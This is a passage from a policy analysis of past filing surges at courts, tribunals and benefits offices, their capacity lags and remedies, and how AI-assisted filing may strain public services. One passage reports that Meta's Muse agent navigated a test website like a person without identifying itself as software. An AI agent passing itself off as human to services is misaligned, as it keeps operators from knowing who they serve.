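| Stolen-identity tax refunds | Electronic filing | None added; checks after 5 to 6 years | 8 to 10 years | Building |
| Employee Retention Credit | Promoters | None added; law after almost 3 years | Unknown | Deciding |
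| Dutch valuation objections | No-win-no-fee firms | None added; law after 12 years | 14 years | Deciding |

Deciding what to do took longest in seven of the 13 episodes. Fix the Court's *The Judiciary Needs More Judges. The JUDGES Act Would Do That* (2024), from a group that campaigns for changes to the federal courts, reports that the courts have requested judgeships every two years since about 2000 but have not received what they requested. VA could change its methods without a new law, but it didn't launch its plan to end the backlog until 2013, according to Sinoway (2015), who wrote for a veterans' association. Its surge had begun four years earlier.

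Hiring or training was the longest delay at the states' unemployment offices, the IRS in the pandemic and the British tribunals, where somebody released money or permission fairly early. Faster decisions by politicians would have helped most of the other bodies a good deal, but these three would have gained more from a list of trained people ready to start.

### Delays that have not ended

A typical delay is hard to calculate because the federal courts' capacity lag is known only to exceed 21 years. Leaving the courts out would make public bodies look faster than they are, since longer delays are more likely to be unfinished. Treating 21 years as the final figure would have the same effect, though a smaller one. A median can often avoid the problem because it depends only on the delays in the middle.

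| Type of body | Capacity lags | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and tribunals | 4 | Almost 2 to over 21 years | At least 3.2 years |
| Benefits offices | 4 | 1 month to 5 years | About 2 years |
| Tax agencies | 1 | 34 months | Too few |
| All | 9 | 1 month to over 21 years | 3 years |

The overall median of the nine lags is three years, the time Germany took to set up an extra panel for diesel appeals. The two unfinished lags, in the federal courts and at the Fair Work Commission, are already longer than that, so their final lengths won't change the median. The choice of German date matters more, because the panel helped only the highest civil court, and the lower courts waited six years for the lead-case procedure. With six years for Germany, the overall median would be between 3.4 and 4 years, and the median for courts and tribunals would be at least 4.7.

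None of the four benefits offices had a delay close to their median of about two years. Two added staff within four months, during a pandemic that nobody could overlook, and the other two took four and five years to deal with queues that lengthened gradually.

Recovery times are harder to summarise because only five of the eleven are complete. The median of those five is nine years. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, also counts the incomplete ones. Seven episodes have records of six years or more, and two of them recovered at six years, which leaves 71% still waiting. Of the four with records of nine years or more, one recovered at about nine, which leaves 54%. Of the three with records of 14 years or more, one recovered at 14, which leaves 36%. The median by this method is 14 years, because that is when the share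 still waiting first drops below half.

That figure rests on a single Dutch case, and the method assumes that the unfinished episodes would go on like the finished ones. A safer claim is that the typical recovery took more than nine years, at least among documented surges.

### What each remedy achieved

| Remedy | Speed | Effect on the backlog | Cost to people with good claims | Whether it lasted |
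|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra staff | 4 months for temporary staff, 2 to 5 years for judges | Good if support staff come too and demand eases | Waiting while recruits train | Often not; the IRS lost 28% of its staff in a year |
| Fewer checks | Days or weeks | Very good for simple payments | Low, apart from overpayments to repay | Temporary; errors took 6 years to subside |
| Scalable systems | 1 to 7 years to build, then immediate | Very good for routine cases, small where an official must decide | Low, except for people locked out of accounts | Mostly |
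| Identity checks | Months to 6 years | Reports by refund-fraud victims fell 71% | Weeks or months without money for some | Yes, but thieves moved to other programmes |
| Fees and caps | Months, once in force | Filings fell 43% (US prisoners) to about two-thirds (British workers) | High; success rates did not rise | British fees 4 years, US prison law 30 so far |
| Lead cases | 6 years to pass, used at once | Untested | Low, though suspended suits wait | In force since 2024 |
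| Removing the middleman's profit | 12 years to pass, 2 more to work | Firms' objections fell by three-quarters in a year | Low; owners filed more themselves | So far; the Supreme Court upheld most of it |

Reducing checks and charging fees work fastest, but taxpayers bear the cost of fewer checks, and fees fall on people with small but sound claims. The remedies that do the least harm to sound claims, such as scalable systems and the Dutch cut in firms' earnings, took years to put in place. An institution that waits for a surge before choosing a remedy will probably have only the fast ones available.

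As Schmitz and colleagues argue, rationing is quicker than adding capacity once a government has decided on it. But in the four episodes in the first table where a public body rationed instead of expanding, the rationing took effect a median of almost nine years after the surge began, about three times the median capacity lag. Four cases are a small sample, and debt-collection suits and Dutch objections both grew slowly enough to ignore for a while. Still, the comparison suggests that a legislature that could ration quickly may not do so.

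The number of new staff is a poor guide to how much an institution's capacity has grown. The Social Security Administration's *Workload of SSA's Administrative Law Judges* lists 1,265 judges in fiscal 2015, each deciding 44 cases a month, and 1,430 in fiscal 2017, each deciding 40. The agency had 13% more judges but too few decision writers, and it decided only about 3% more cases.

The average wait for a Social Security hearing decision fell slowly despite extra money in fiscal 2017 and 2018. According to AAHD (2018), a disability organisation, it fell from a peak of 633 days in September 2017 to 594 at the end of June 2018. At that pace it would not have reached the agency's old target of 270 days until 2024. The Social Security Administration credits the money for the shrinking queue, but its auditors could not confirm this.

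VA got more work out of its existing staff. It had cut its backlog to 98,535 claims by August 2015, 84% below the 2013 peak, and then stopped requiring overtime, according to Government Executive's *VA Cuts Disability Claims Backlog Below 100,000* (2015). At the start of 2016, it had a little over 75,000 claims older than 125 days, a member said at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2016). The backlog had kept falling for several months without the required overtime, which suggests that some of the gain was permanent.

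Decision quality did not obviously suffer. WUSF's *VA Says Claims Backlog Cut Below 100,000 Cases* (2015) reports that VA put its accuracy at 91% in 2015, up from about 83% in 2011. In *VA Makes Gains in Faster Disability Claims Processing* (2015), the department credited automation and better processes, but the speaker at the House hearing complained that the electronic claims system was unfinished and not working as intended. Both may be right, since an unfinished system can still be better than paper.

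VA did better on first decisions than any other American office in the first table, but its record is much more ordinary when appeals are included. In March 2015 about 293,500 appeals were pending, according to Sinoway, and the number had risen for 23 weeks in a row. More veterans were waiting on an appeal than were in the official backlog, which stood at about 213,500.

### Small steps and sudden jumps in budgets

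Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in the 1960s that budget-makers have too many programmes to compare them all on their merits, so they accept last year's budget as a base and argue about a small increase or cut. He and two colleagues turned this into equations. If an agency always asks for 1.08 times last year's money and Congress always grants 95% of the request, the budget grows by about 2.6% a year (1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026), give or take a random disturbance. Workload enters the equations only as one of the disturbances, so an agency's filings could rise by a third and its budget would still grow by about 2.6%.

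If budgets moved this way, a chart of their yearly percentage changes would form a bell curve, with most changes small and very large ones almost unknown. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner tested this by putting the yearly inflation-adjusted changes in each category of US federal spending since the late 1940s on one chart. It had far more tiny changes than a bell curve would, far more huge ones, and fewer moderate ones. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, meaning long periods of little change broken by sudden jumps.

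Jones and Baumgartner (2005) explain the pattern as disproportionate information processing. Governments receive many more signals of trouble than they can attend to, so they underreact to most of them. A neglected problem grows until it forces its way onto the agenda, and governments then overreact or at least catch up all at once. Suppose a tribunal's workload rises by 6% a year and its budget by 2%. After five years the workload is 34% higher and the budget 10% higher, so the budget would need to jump by about 21% to close the gap. The budget would then show five years of small increases followed by a large one, even though the workload had risen steadily.

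*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, reports the same pattern in several Western democracies, with increases more abrupt than cuts in most of them. The paper describes budget changes with a power function, in which the frequency of changes falls much more slowly with size than on a bell curve. If one change in 22 exceeds 20%, about one in 16,000 would exceed 40% on a bell curve, compared with perhaps one in 88 under a power function.

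Two of the researchers later warned against identifying power functions from a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. The warning appears in a 2020 article by Fatke, Breunig and Jones, which PoliSciData summarises in *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*. It concerns the exact shape of the curve, but the large jumps are in the data whichever curve fits best.

*Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking* raises a more serious objection. Jumps in a chart of budget changes are evidence of a poor response only if needs change smoothly. If a service's workload changes by 2% in nine years out of ten and by 30% in the tenth, a government that matched every change exactly would make nine small budget changes and one large one. Demand surges are sudden by definition, so budget changes alone do not show whether a government ignores need or follows it closely.

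### Whether the cases fit

The episodes in the first table give dates for both workload and funding. Federal judgeships are the clearest example of little change, with only 34 new district seats in 36 years. The IRS budget looks like a typical case of sudden change after a long drift, with a decade of decline followed by the huge grant of 2022. But by March 2025 Congress had cancelled just over half of that grant. The cancellations fit poorly with the claim that a large jump settles the matter for a long time, and with the finding that cuts tend to be less abrupt than increases.

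The Fair Work Commission's budget behaved as Wildavsky's equations would predict, shrinking by about 2% in 2025–26 while applications grew by about a fifth.

Social Security's hearing offices fit neither account well. Requests rose by 48% between 2007 and 2011, and the number of judges rose by 41% between 2008 and 2013, or about 7% a year. The response was fairly proportionate but a couple of years late. Universal Credit's managers could respond for a while without new money by moving staff between jobs, and the Treasury's funding came later. So punctuated equilibrium describes the two worst American cases better than it describes public bodies in general. It also does not predict when funding will jump, so a tribunal president could not tell from it whether the wait would be three years or thirty.

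Research on public administration helps somewhat in explaining who gets money sooner. In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues (2023) note that democratic governments produce more policies than they can implement, and find that the gap varies by country and sector. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) compare six countries in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on overloaded agencies. Between 1976 and 2020, the average stock of environmental policies in those countries grew by 662% and that of social policies by 28%, but administrative resources in both fields stagnated or shrank.

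Knill and colleagues find that agencies cope better when politicians cannot easily blame them for failure, when they can press for more resources, and when their staff are willing and able to make up for overload. Denmark's environmental agency has formal procedures that make policymakers assess whether a new regulation is feasible before adopting it. Germany's federal employment agency negotiates directly with the government over labour market programmes. Britain's Environment Agency, which has no such channel, received new duties along with large budget cuts.

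This fits the pandemic fairly well. British ministers were accountable for both the rules and the payments of Universal Credit, while Congress designed benefits that 53 agencies had to pay. It also fits the federal courts, since litigants who wait years for a trial are more likely to blame the court than the Senate.

But the Danish safeguard applies only when a ministry proposes a new policy. A rise in claims under an existing law, because filing has become easier, does not trigger an assessment. Limiting new rules would not help much either. Eighteen democracies have adopted schemes that require them to repeal an old rule for each new one, but Knill and colleagues doubt that these work, because governments mostly police themselves. Some US agencies got around the requirement by putting more provisions into each rule.

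### Weak points in the comparison

The episodes above are not a fair sample, because auditors and journalists write about offices in trouble. In fiscal 2017, when Social Security's hearings queue was over a million, the state disability offices kept up with their claims. They received 2.44 million and decided 2.49 million, according to the Social Security Administration, and had about two and a half months of work in hand, compared with 18 months for the hearing offices. Surges that offices absorb seldom get their own reports, so the medians above are probably too long. A fairer study would choose the institutions before anyone knew how they had done, for example by following all 53 American unemployment agencies or all 94 federal district courts through the same years.

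The start of a surge is also a matter of judgement. The five-year lag for Social Security hearings is counted from 2004. But *Social Security Administration Disability Backlog Lowered* (Harkin, 2009) reports that the agency had ended a year with fewer hearings pending than the year before for the first time since 1999. Counted from then, the lag would be nine years or more and the recovery would take about 20.

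Sources disagree on when VA began to measure its backlog. Government Executive gives 2009, while the North Dakota Department of Veterans Affairs and WUSF give 2007. An office that starts counting old claims only once they have become a problem has no record of what was normal before. These doubts hardly affect the overall median of three years, because both agencies are well above it on any plausible date, but they matter much more for the recovery times.

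Technology was the main cause of only a few of these surges. By making filing easier, it clearly drove the stolen-identity refunds and the debt-collection suits, and it helped drive the Dutch objections, the German template suits and the growth at the Fair Work Commission. In three of those five episodes the authorities rationed and added no capacity, so the three-year median comes mostly from recessions, pandemics, an ageing population and changes in the law. Eight of the 13 episodes are American, and Congress was involved in most of them. A country whose parliament can pass a procedural law in 27 days, as Australia's did, may have shorter delays than this record suggests, at least when the remedy needs no money.

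## What the record predicts for AI-driven demand

The median capacity lag in the earlier surges was three years. How far behind a court or agency falls with that lag depends on how fast its filings grow. Suppose filings grow by a share g every year, and capacity always equals the number of filings that arrived L years earlier. After t years, the office receives (1+g)^t times its original number of filings and can decide (1+g)^(t−L) times that number. Demand is therefore (1+g)^L times capacity.

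Applications to Australia's Fair Work Commission have been growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, if capacity lags demand by three years, applications are 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 times capacity, and the clearance rate is 58%. With a one-year lag, applications are 1.2 times capacity and the clearance rate is 83%.

Other tribunals have seen faster growth. Claims by individuals to British employment tribunals rose by 39% in 2025–26, according to official statistics cited in Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026). The table also includes the 55% rise at some German social courts and a hypothetical service whose filings double every year.

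| Yearly growth in filings | One-year lag | Three-year lag | Five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Fair Work Commission) | 1.20 | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| 39% (British employment tribunals) | 1.39 | 2.69 | 5.19 |
| 55% (some German social courts) | 1.55 | 3.72 | 8.95 |
| 100% (imaginary) | 2 | 8 | 32 |

Even if filings grow at a constant rate, the backlog grows each year that capacity stays fixed. If an office receives and decides 10,000 cases a year and filings then start to grow by 20% a year, it will receive 12,000, 14,400 and 17,280 cases in the next three years. Without new capacity, it will still decide 10,000 a year and end the third year with a backlog of 13,680 cases, or about 16 months of work.

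If past delays hold, a court whose filings began to climb in early 2025 would have added capacity at work in early 2028, three years later. Recovery typically took more than nine years, so the backlog would last until at least 2034. An average office would probably add capacity and recover sooner, since the record mostly covers offices in trouble.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The Fair Work Commission is a good test of the formula because its applications grew by roughly the assumed amount over three years. The formula gives a clearance rate of 58%. The actual rate in the year to January 2026 was about 95%, because staff and members decided many more cases than before on a budget that was starting to shrink. The formula assumes that nobody changes how they work while waiting for money, so it is closer to a worst case than to a central estimate.

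But capacity can fall during a surge, and the formula then understates the effect. British employment tribunals closed 12% fewer cases in 2025–26, and their open caseload rose by 55%. If they had received and closed 100 claims the year before, they would have received 139 and closed 88 in 2025–26, a clearance rate of 63%. The 51 left over would account for the 55% increase, which implies about 93 open claims at the start of the year and 144 at the end, or about 20 months of work at the current pace. The true position is worse, because the tribunals had been falling behind for several years. Harrison reports in *The low down* that they are listing some cases for 2030.

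Growth in arguable claims also has a limit. If one in four workers with an arguable claim files one today, such claims can at most quadruple. That would take between seven and eight years at 20% a year and two years at 100%, so they could not grow by the factor of 8 in the table. Hopeless claims and information requests have no such limit, since one person can send as many requests as they like.

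Case counts also miss changes in the work each case takes. If the number of cases grew by 20% a year and each took 10% more work every year, the workload would grow by 32% a year. After a three-year lag it would be 2.3 times its starting level, compared with 1.73 times if the work per case stayed the same. Irish Legal News' *Britain* quotes the minutes of a March meeting in which two senior tribunal judges agreed that AI was probably behind more complex claims and inflated demands for compensation. They also linked AI to a more than hundredfold rise in applications for interim relief, an urgent order that makes an employer reinstate a worker or pay their wages. There used to be about 20 applications a year, and most tribunal offices now receive about 20 a month, which is a hundredfold rise only if the old figure covered the whole country. These applications also delay other cases, because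 judges have to take them ahead of cases that have waited longer.

### Whether public services will be overwhelmed

The Economist predicts that the British state's ability to function will soon get "dramatically worse", in an article excerpted in The Living Library's *How AI is breaking the British state*. It describes the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each using it for their own gain. An appeal against a parking ticket helps the driver who files it, but if everyone appeals, nobody gets an answer. It argues that 20th-century governments could grant broad rights to complain, object and appeal because few people had the time or money to use them fully.

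The Economist overstates AI's role when it attributes the 55% rise in the employment tribunals' backlog largely to claims made with AI. In the simple example above, 39 of the 51 extra open cases came from new claims and 12 from the fall in cases closed. New claims therefore explain at most about three-quarters of the increase, and AI did not cause all of those claims.

Schmitz and colleagues do not expect public institutions to collapse. They find that the strain so far has been modest compared with earlier surges of mass-produced public comments, and that most official responses have been small. When a Japanese consultation on energy policy received a surge of AI-written comments, for instance, the authorities blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to resort to fees and other barriers, because nothing else is quick enough once a surge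 has begun. They compare this to "muddling through", the political scientist Charles Lindblom's phrase for short-term, reactive adjustments that keep an organisation running without serving the public especially well.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem. The Economist complains that governments are doing too little, and Schmitz and colleagues predict what governments will do when they finally act. The forecasts differ mainly on whether barriers will come in time and hold.

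The earlier surges partly support both sides. None of the bodies stopped deciding cases, although several kept people waiting for years. But where governments rationed, they did so a median of almost nine years after the surge began. Some barriers may not be available. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications, as Schmitz and colleagues point out, and Britain's Supreme Court struck down the tribunal fees. Other barriers become less effective as AI improves. The puzzles that websites use to tell people from software no longer work reliably, and a chatbot can fill in a long form as easily as a short one.

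The earlier surges also differed from this one in a way that supports The Economist's position. Most hit one service at a time, or hit benefits offices while other work could pause. Britain's benefits ministry got through spring 2020 by moving about 10,000 people from other jobs. If tribunals, ombudsmen, councils and benefits offices all receive more filings at once, none of them has staff to lend.

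Like Schmitz and colleagues, Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, expects governments to use barriers, but he is more pessimistic about them. Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, has discussed the problem with dozens of British public servants. Most are turning to more staff or more friction and know it will not be enough. He expects governments to cut back the right of appeal severely, because AI will appeal every refusal by default, and to attach a fee or some other hurdle to whatever remains. He thinks this will cause "real suffering for people who had a case". His firm advises public bodies on digital services, so he has an interest in their taking the threat seriously, but British tribunal fees had the effect he describes.

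### Whether AI in government will close the gap

Another group expects officials to keep up by using AI themselves. Boost's *The future of government in an agent-driven world* (2026) attributes this vision to the Tony Blair Institute and a Berlin paper called *The Agentic State*, both of which describe a government where AI agents handle casework and deal with the public. As prime minister, Keir Starmer said in a speech quoted in Elsewhen's *The Agentic State* that staff could get through a hundred planning records a day with AI, compared with the usual average of five.

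A twentyfold speedup on one task is credible, but if that task takes up a tenth of an official's day, the official finishes only about 10% more cases. To keep pace with 20% annual growth in filings, an office has to cut the total time per case by about 17% every year. If each case also requires 10% more work each year, the cut has to be 24%. One good tool might achieve that for a year or two, after which the office would need another.

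Agencies that already use AI heavily are more cautious than the vision papers. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said in July 2026 that AI would not replace claims processors. A member of Congress said some employees had found that the department's claims technology produced incorrect information. In November the IRS was still piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases, and a person will make the decision, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026).

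Governments have been faster to use AI where it increases demand. In September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility. It cannot file applications yet (The News International, 2026, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*). An executive order requires agencies to connect many of their services to it (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*). The site should help people who didn't know they qualified for benefits, but it will also send them to Social Security, which has lost judges and is under a hiring freeze, and to other agencies that have shrunk since 2025.

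### Whether the new demand is unmet need

Some writers do not think institutions should try to hold back the rise in filings. Manthorpe, in *Westminster is asking the wrong question about AI*, argues that many public services survive only because they are hard to reach and inconvenient to use, which limits demand. Loosemore goes further and says that people who gave up on a form still needed help and turned up later elsewhere in the system, at greater cost. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, describes British workers who cannot afford a lawyer and welcomes tools that help them pursue claims for unpaid wages and unfair dismissal. If these writers are right, a rise in claims is partly a sign that the law is finally working as written, and the natural response is to pay for handling them.

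The evidence on claim quality mostly favors the claimants. Self-represented plaintiffs in the US federal courts did about as well after ChatGPT as before it, and most Americans who complete the disability appeals process eventually win. But paying more valid claims is expensive. If AI raised the share of entitled people who claim a benefit from 60% to 90%, spending on the benefit would rise by half, which usually costs far more than the staff to process the claims. Schmitz and colleagues think governments that cannot afford this are likely to reduce the benefit, spreading the same money over more people. That could be fairer than the current system, where the people who struggle most with forms get nothing, but most ministers would be reluctant to announce it.

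Loosemore proposes replacing claims with offers. With a person's consent, the state would use what it already knows to tell them what it thinks they are owed and ask them to correct any mistakes. The British state pension already works much like this. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, recommends similar proactive services in *When AI floods government services* (2026). However, Schmitz helped to develop the article, so it is not independent support for his team's view.

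Offers would remove much AI-written text, because nobody has to argue for something they have already received. They work where the answer depends on facts the state holds, such as age or income, but not where it depends on why an employer dismissed someone, which no database records. Loosemore accepts that a machine needs clear rules and that officials would therefore lose some discretion in unusual cases. Systems on this scale have also taken years to build.

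### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues list 13 factors that could predict how badly AI-assisted filing will strain a service. Five concern how likely a surge is, including how capable and widely available AI agents are, how easily software can use the service's website, and how much effort a request takes. The other eight concern the harm a surge would do, including how much slack the budget has and whether officials can process simple cases automatically. They drew the factors from theory and past surges and have not tested whether the list has predictive value.

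In their account, who is at risk soon depends mostly on how much money a successful claim brings, how far effort has held demand down, and whether the law obliges officials to answer. A person who files only for the money will do so when the chance of winning times the payout is worth more than the effort of filing, so easier filing brings in claims that were previously worth too little to justify the effort.

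AI could make even unlikely council tax appeals in England worth submitting. Loosemore, in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, asked an AI agent whether his home's tax band was fair compared with his neighbours'. It replied that his band was higher and suggested what to do next. Loosemore stopped there, but believes the agent would have gathered floor areas and past sale prices, then written and submitted an appeal, all for about 12p. If an appeal could save £250, a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning would be worth 25p, about twice what the agent would have cost, though hardly anyone would spend a weekend preparing an appeal themselves at those odds.

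The table applies the factors to three kinds of case.

| | Civil lawsuit | Property tax appeal | Disability benefit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Often thousands | Usually hundreds | Years of monthly payments |
| Effort that held demand down | Legal drafting and procedure | Finding comparable homes, writing the appeal | Long forms, medical evidence, repeated appeals |
| How much of it AI removes | Drafting, but not proof of the facts | Nearly all | Forms and appeals, but not medical examinations |
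| Duty to answer | A judge must deal with every valid suit | The authority must answer | Officials must decide, and judges must hear appeals |
| Can officials charge a fee? | Usually, with exemptions | Sometimes | Often illegal |

Tax appeals are likely to grow fastest in number, because AI removes nearly all the effort of appealing and the amounts were too small for most people to bother before. They are also the easiest of the three to handle, because most of the relevant facts are already in official records and an authority can correct an obvious mistake without a hearing. The Dutch cut in no-win-no-fee awards would do much less to limit appeals by owners using their own AI agents, since no firm would lose income.

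Courts face a slower rise in cases but more work on each one. A judge cannot settle a disputed dismissal by checking a database, and a longer complaint brings a longer reply. Most courts already charge filing fees, so governments can easily raise them and are likely to.

Disability benefits could end up the worst off of the three, though they may look the least exposed today. AI cannot produce a genuine medical examination, which should limit new claims. However, Schmitz and colleagues report that people in Brazil have used AI-made medical certificates to claim a temporary disability benefit, and that officials there have introduced AI tools to detect them. Appeals are more exposed. Many refused claimants give up, and a chatbot that drafts the next appeal in a minute would lead some of them to continue, including many with good cases. An agency that cannot charge a fee has to let the queue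 grow or ask the legislature to narrow the rules. Even slow growth in demand would cause trouble, because Social Security took at least five years to add judges. Demand growing 10% a year reaches 1.61 times its starting level after five years, nearly the same as after three years of 20% growth.

Schmitz and colleagues advise governments to audit their services against the factors now, connect the most exposed services to a digital identity system, and have lawyers determine which responses are legal. The legal review would cost the least and could save the most time, since British ministers spent four years defending fees that turned out to be unlawful.

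### Agents that file by themselves

Nearly everything measured so far involves a person who asks a chatbot for text and then submits it. An AI agent could also find the right form, fill it in, submit it, check for a reply and appeal. Filing would then depend much less on anyone's patience. In their 2026 scan, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that agents were doing this on any scale.

Evidence from later in the year suggests that the technology is nearly ready. In October, Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that agents built by Anthropic, acting on their own, had filled out visa applications on a US government website. Loosemore has run several small tests of consumer agents, including one for *User research with AI Agents to disprove a hypothesis* (2026), in which he gave them eight fictional house moves and asked which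 services each person needed to notify. They did well enough with web searches and what they had learned in training that he dropped his plan for a directory to help them. An AI model marked the answers, which is a reason for some caution.

Logging in is a bigger obstacle than finding the service. The agents told Loosemore that GOV.UK One Login, the British government's sign-in system, covered under 1% of the services they would need and did not let users authorise another person, or a program, to act for them. An agent could still sign in with its user's details, which might break the rules but would probably look like an ordinary login to the office.

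Public bodies may therefore miss the change when it comes. *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?* (2026) describes how a friend of Loosemore's used Muse, Meta's personal agent, to look up bin collection dates on Loosemore's test site. Muse navigated the pages like a person and did not identify itself as software. In a second round of tests, reported in *How Agents Show Up* (2026), the site could not recognise Muse on arrival but could do so from the way it clicked and typed. When Muse was free to choose how to use the site, it used the channel for software instead of the pages and identified itself when asked. A bin calendar is much simpler for an agent to use than a benefits portal, but few benefits portals try to detect agents, so the lack of evidence in the 2026 scan is less reassuring than it sounds.

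Agents have also begun to make phone calls. Meta announced in November that its agent Muse could call US businesses for paying subscribers, according to *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (2026). Loosemore notes that Muse is not officially available in Britain and thinks services there probably have a few years before such agents are common. Four British regulators have written to the companies that make these agents, but in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) he says he knows of no published government position on agents that use public services.

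If agents do start filing by themselves, the growth rate in the formula could jump for a year or two, until most people with something to claim have claimed it. A service whose filings tripled in two years would be growing by 73% a year, and if that growth continued, a three-year lag would give a factor of about 5. The growth probably would not continue, but even a threefold rise would be more than almost any body in the earlier surges could handle, except a benefits office with automated payments.

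### The pace of AI and the budget calendar

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human hours, that it completes half the time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the time horizon on its mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

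At METR's rate, the time horizon doubles five times during the 18 months of work on a US federal budget, a 32-fold increase. If that rate held until March 2029, when Britain's current operating budgets end, the time horizon would have grown about 220-fold. The second figure is not a forecast, since trends this steep can change, but a finance ministry setting a budget cannot know what people will be able to do with AI by the time that budget ends.

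AI capability, as measured by METR's time horizon, is growing about tenfold a year, while filings at the worst-affected courts and tribunals are growing by between a fifth and a half. Chatbots could already write a usable complaint in 2024, so a model with a 27-hour time horizon adds little to that task. The number of people who have a grievance, think of using AI and bother to send the result is what limits filings, so it would be a mistake to use METR's growth rate in the lag formula.

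METR's figures matter more for claimants than for the offices that handle their claims. A claimant can use a new model on the day it is released, while most German court tools took two to four years to reach routine use or never did. An office on that timetable will be running a tool several generations older than the software its claimants use. That may not matter much for summarising a file, but it could determine whether the tool is useful for a long task, such as checking every citation in a 4,000-page submission.
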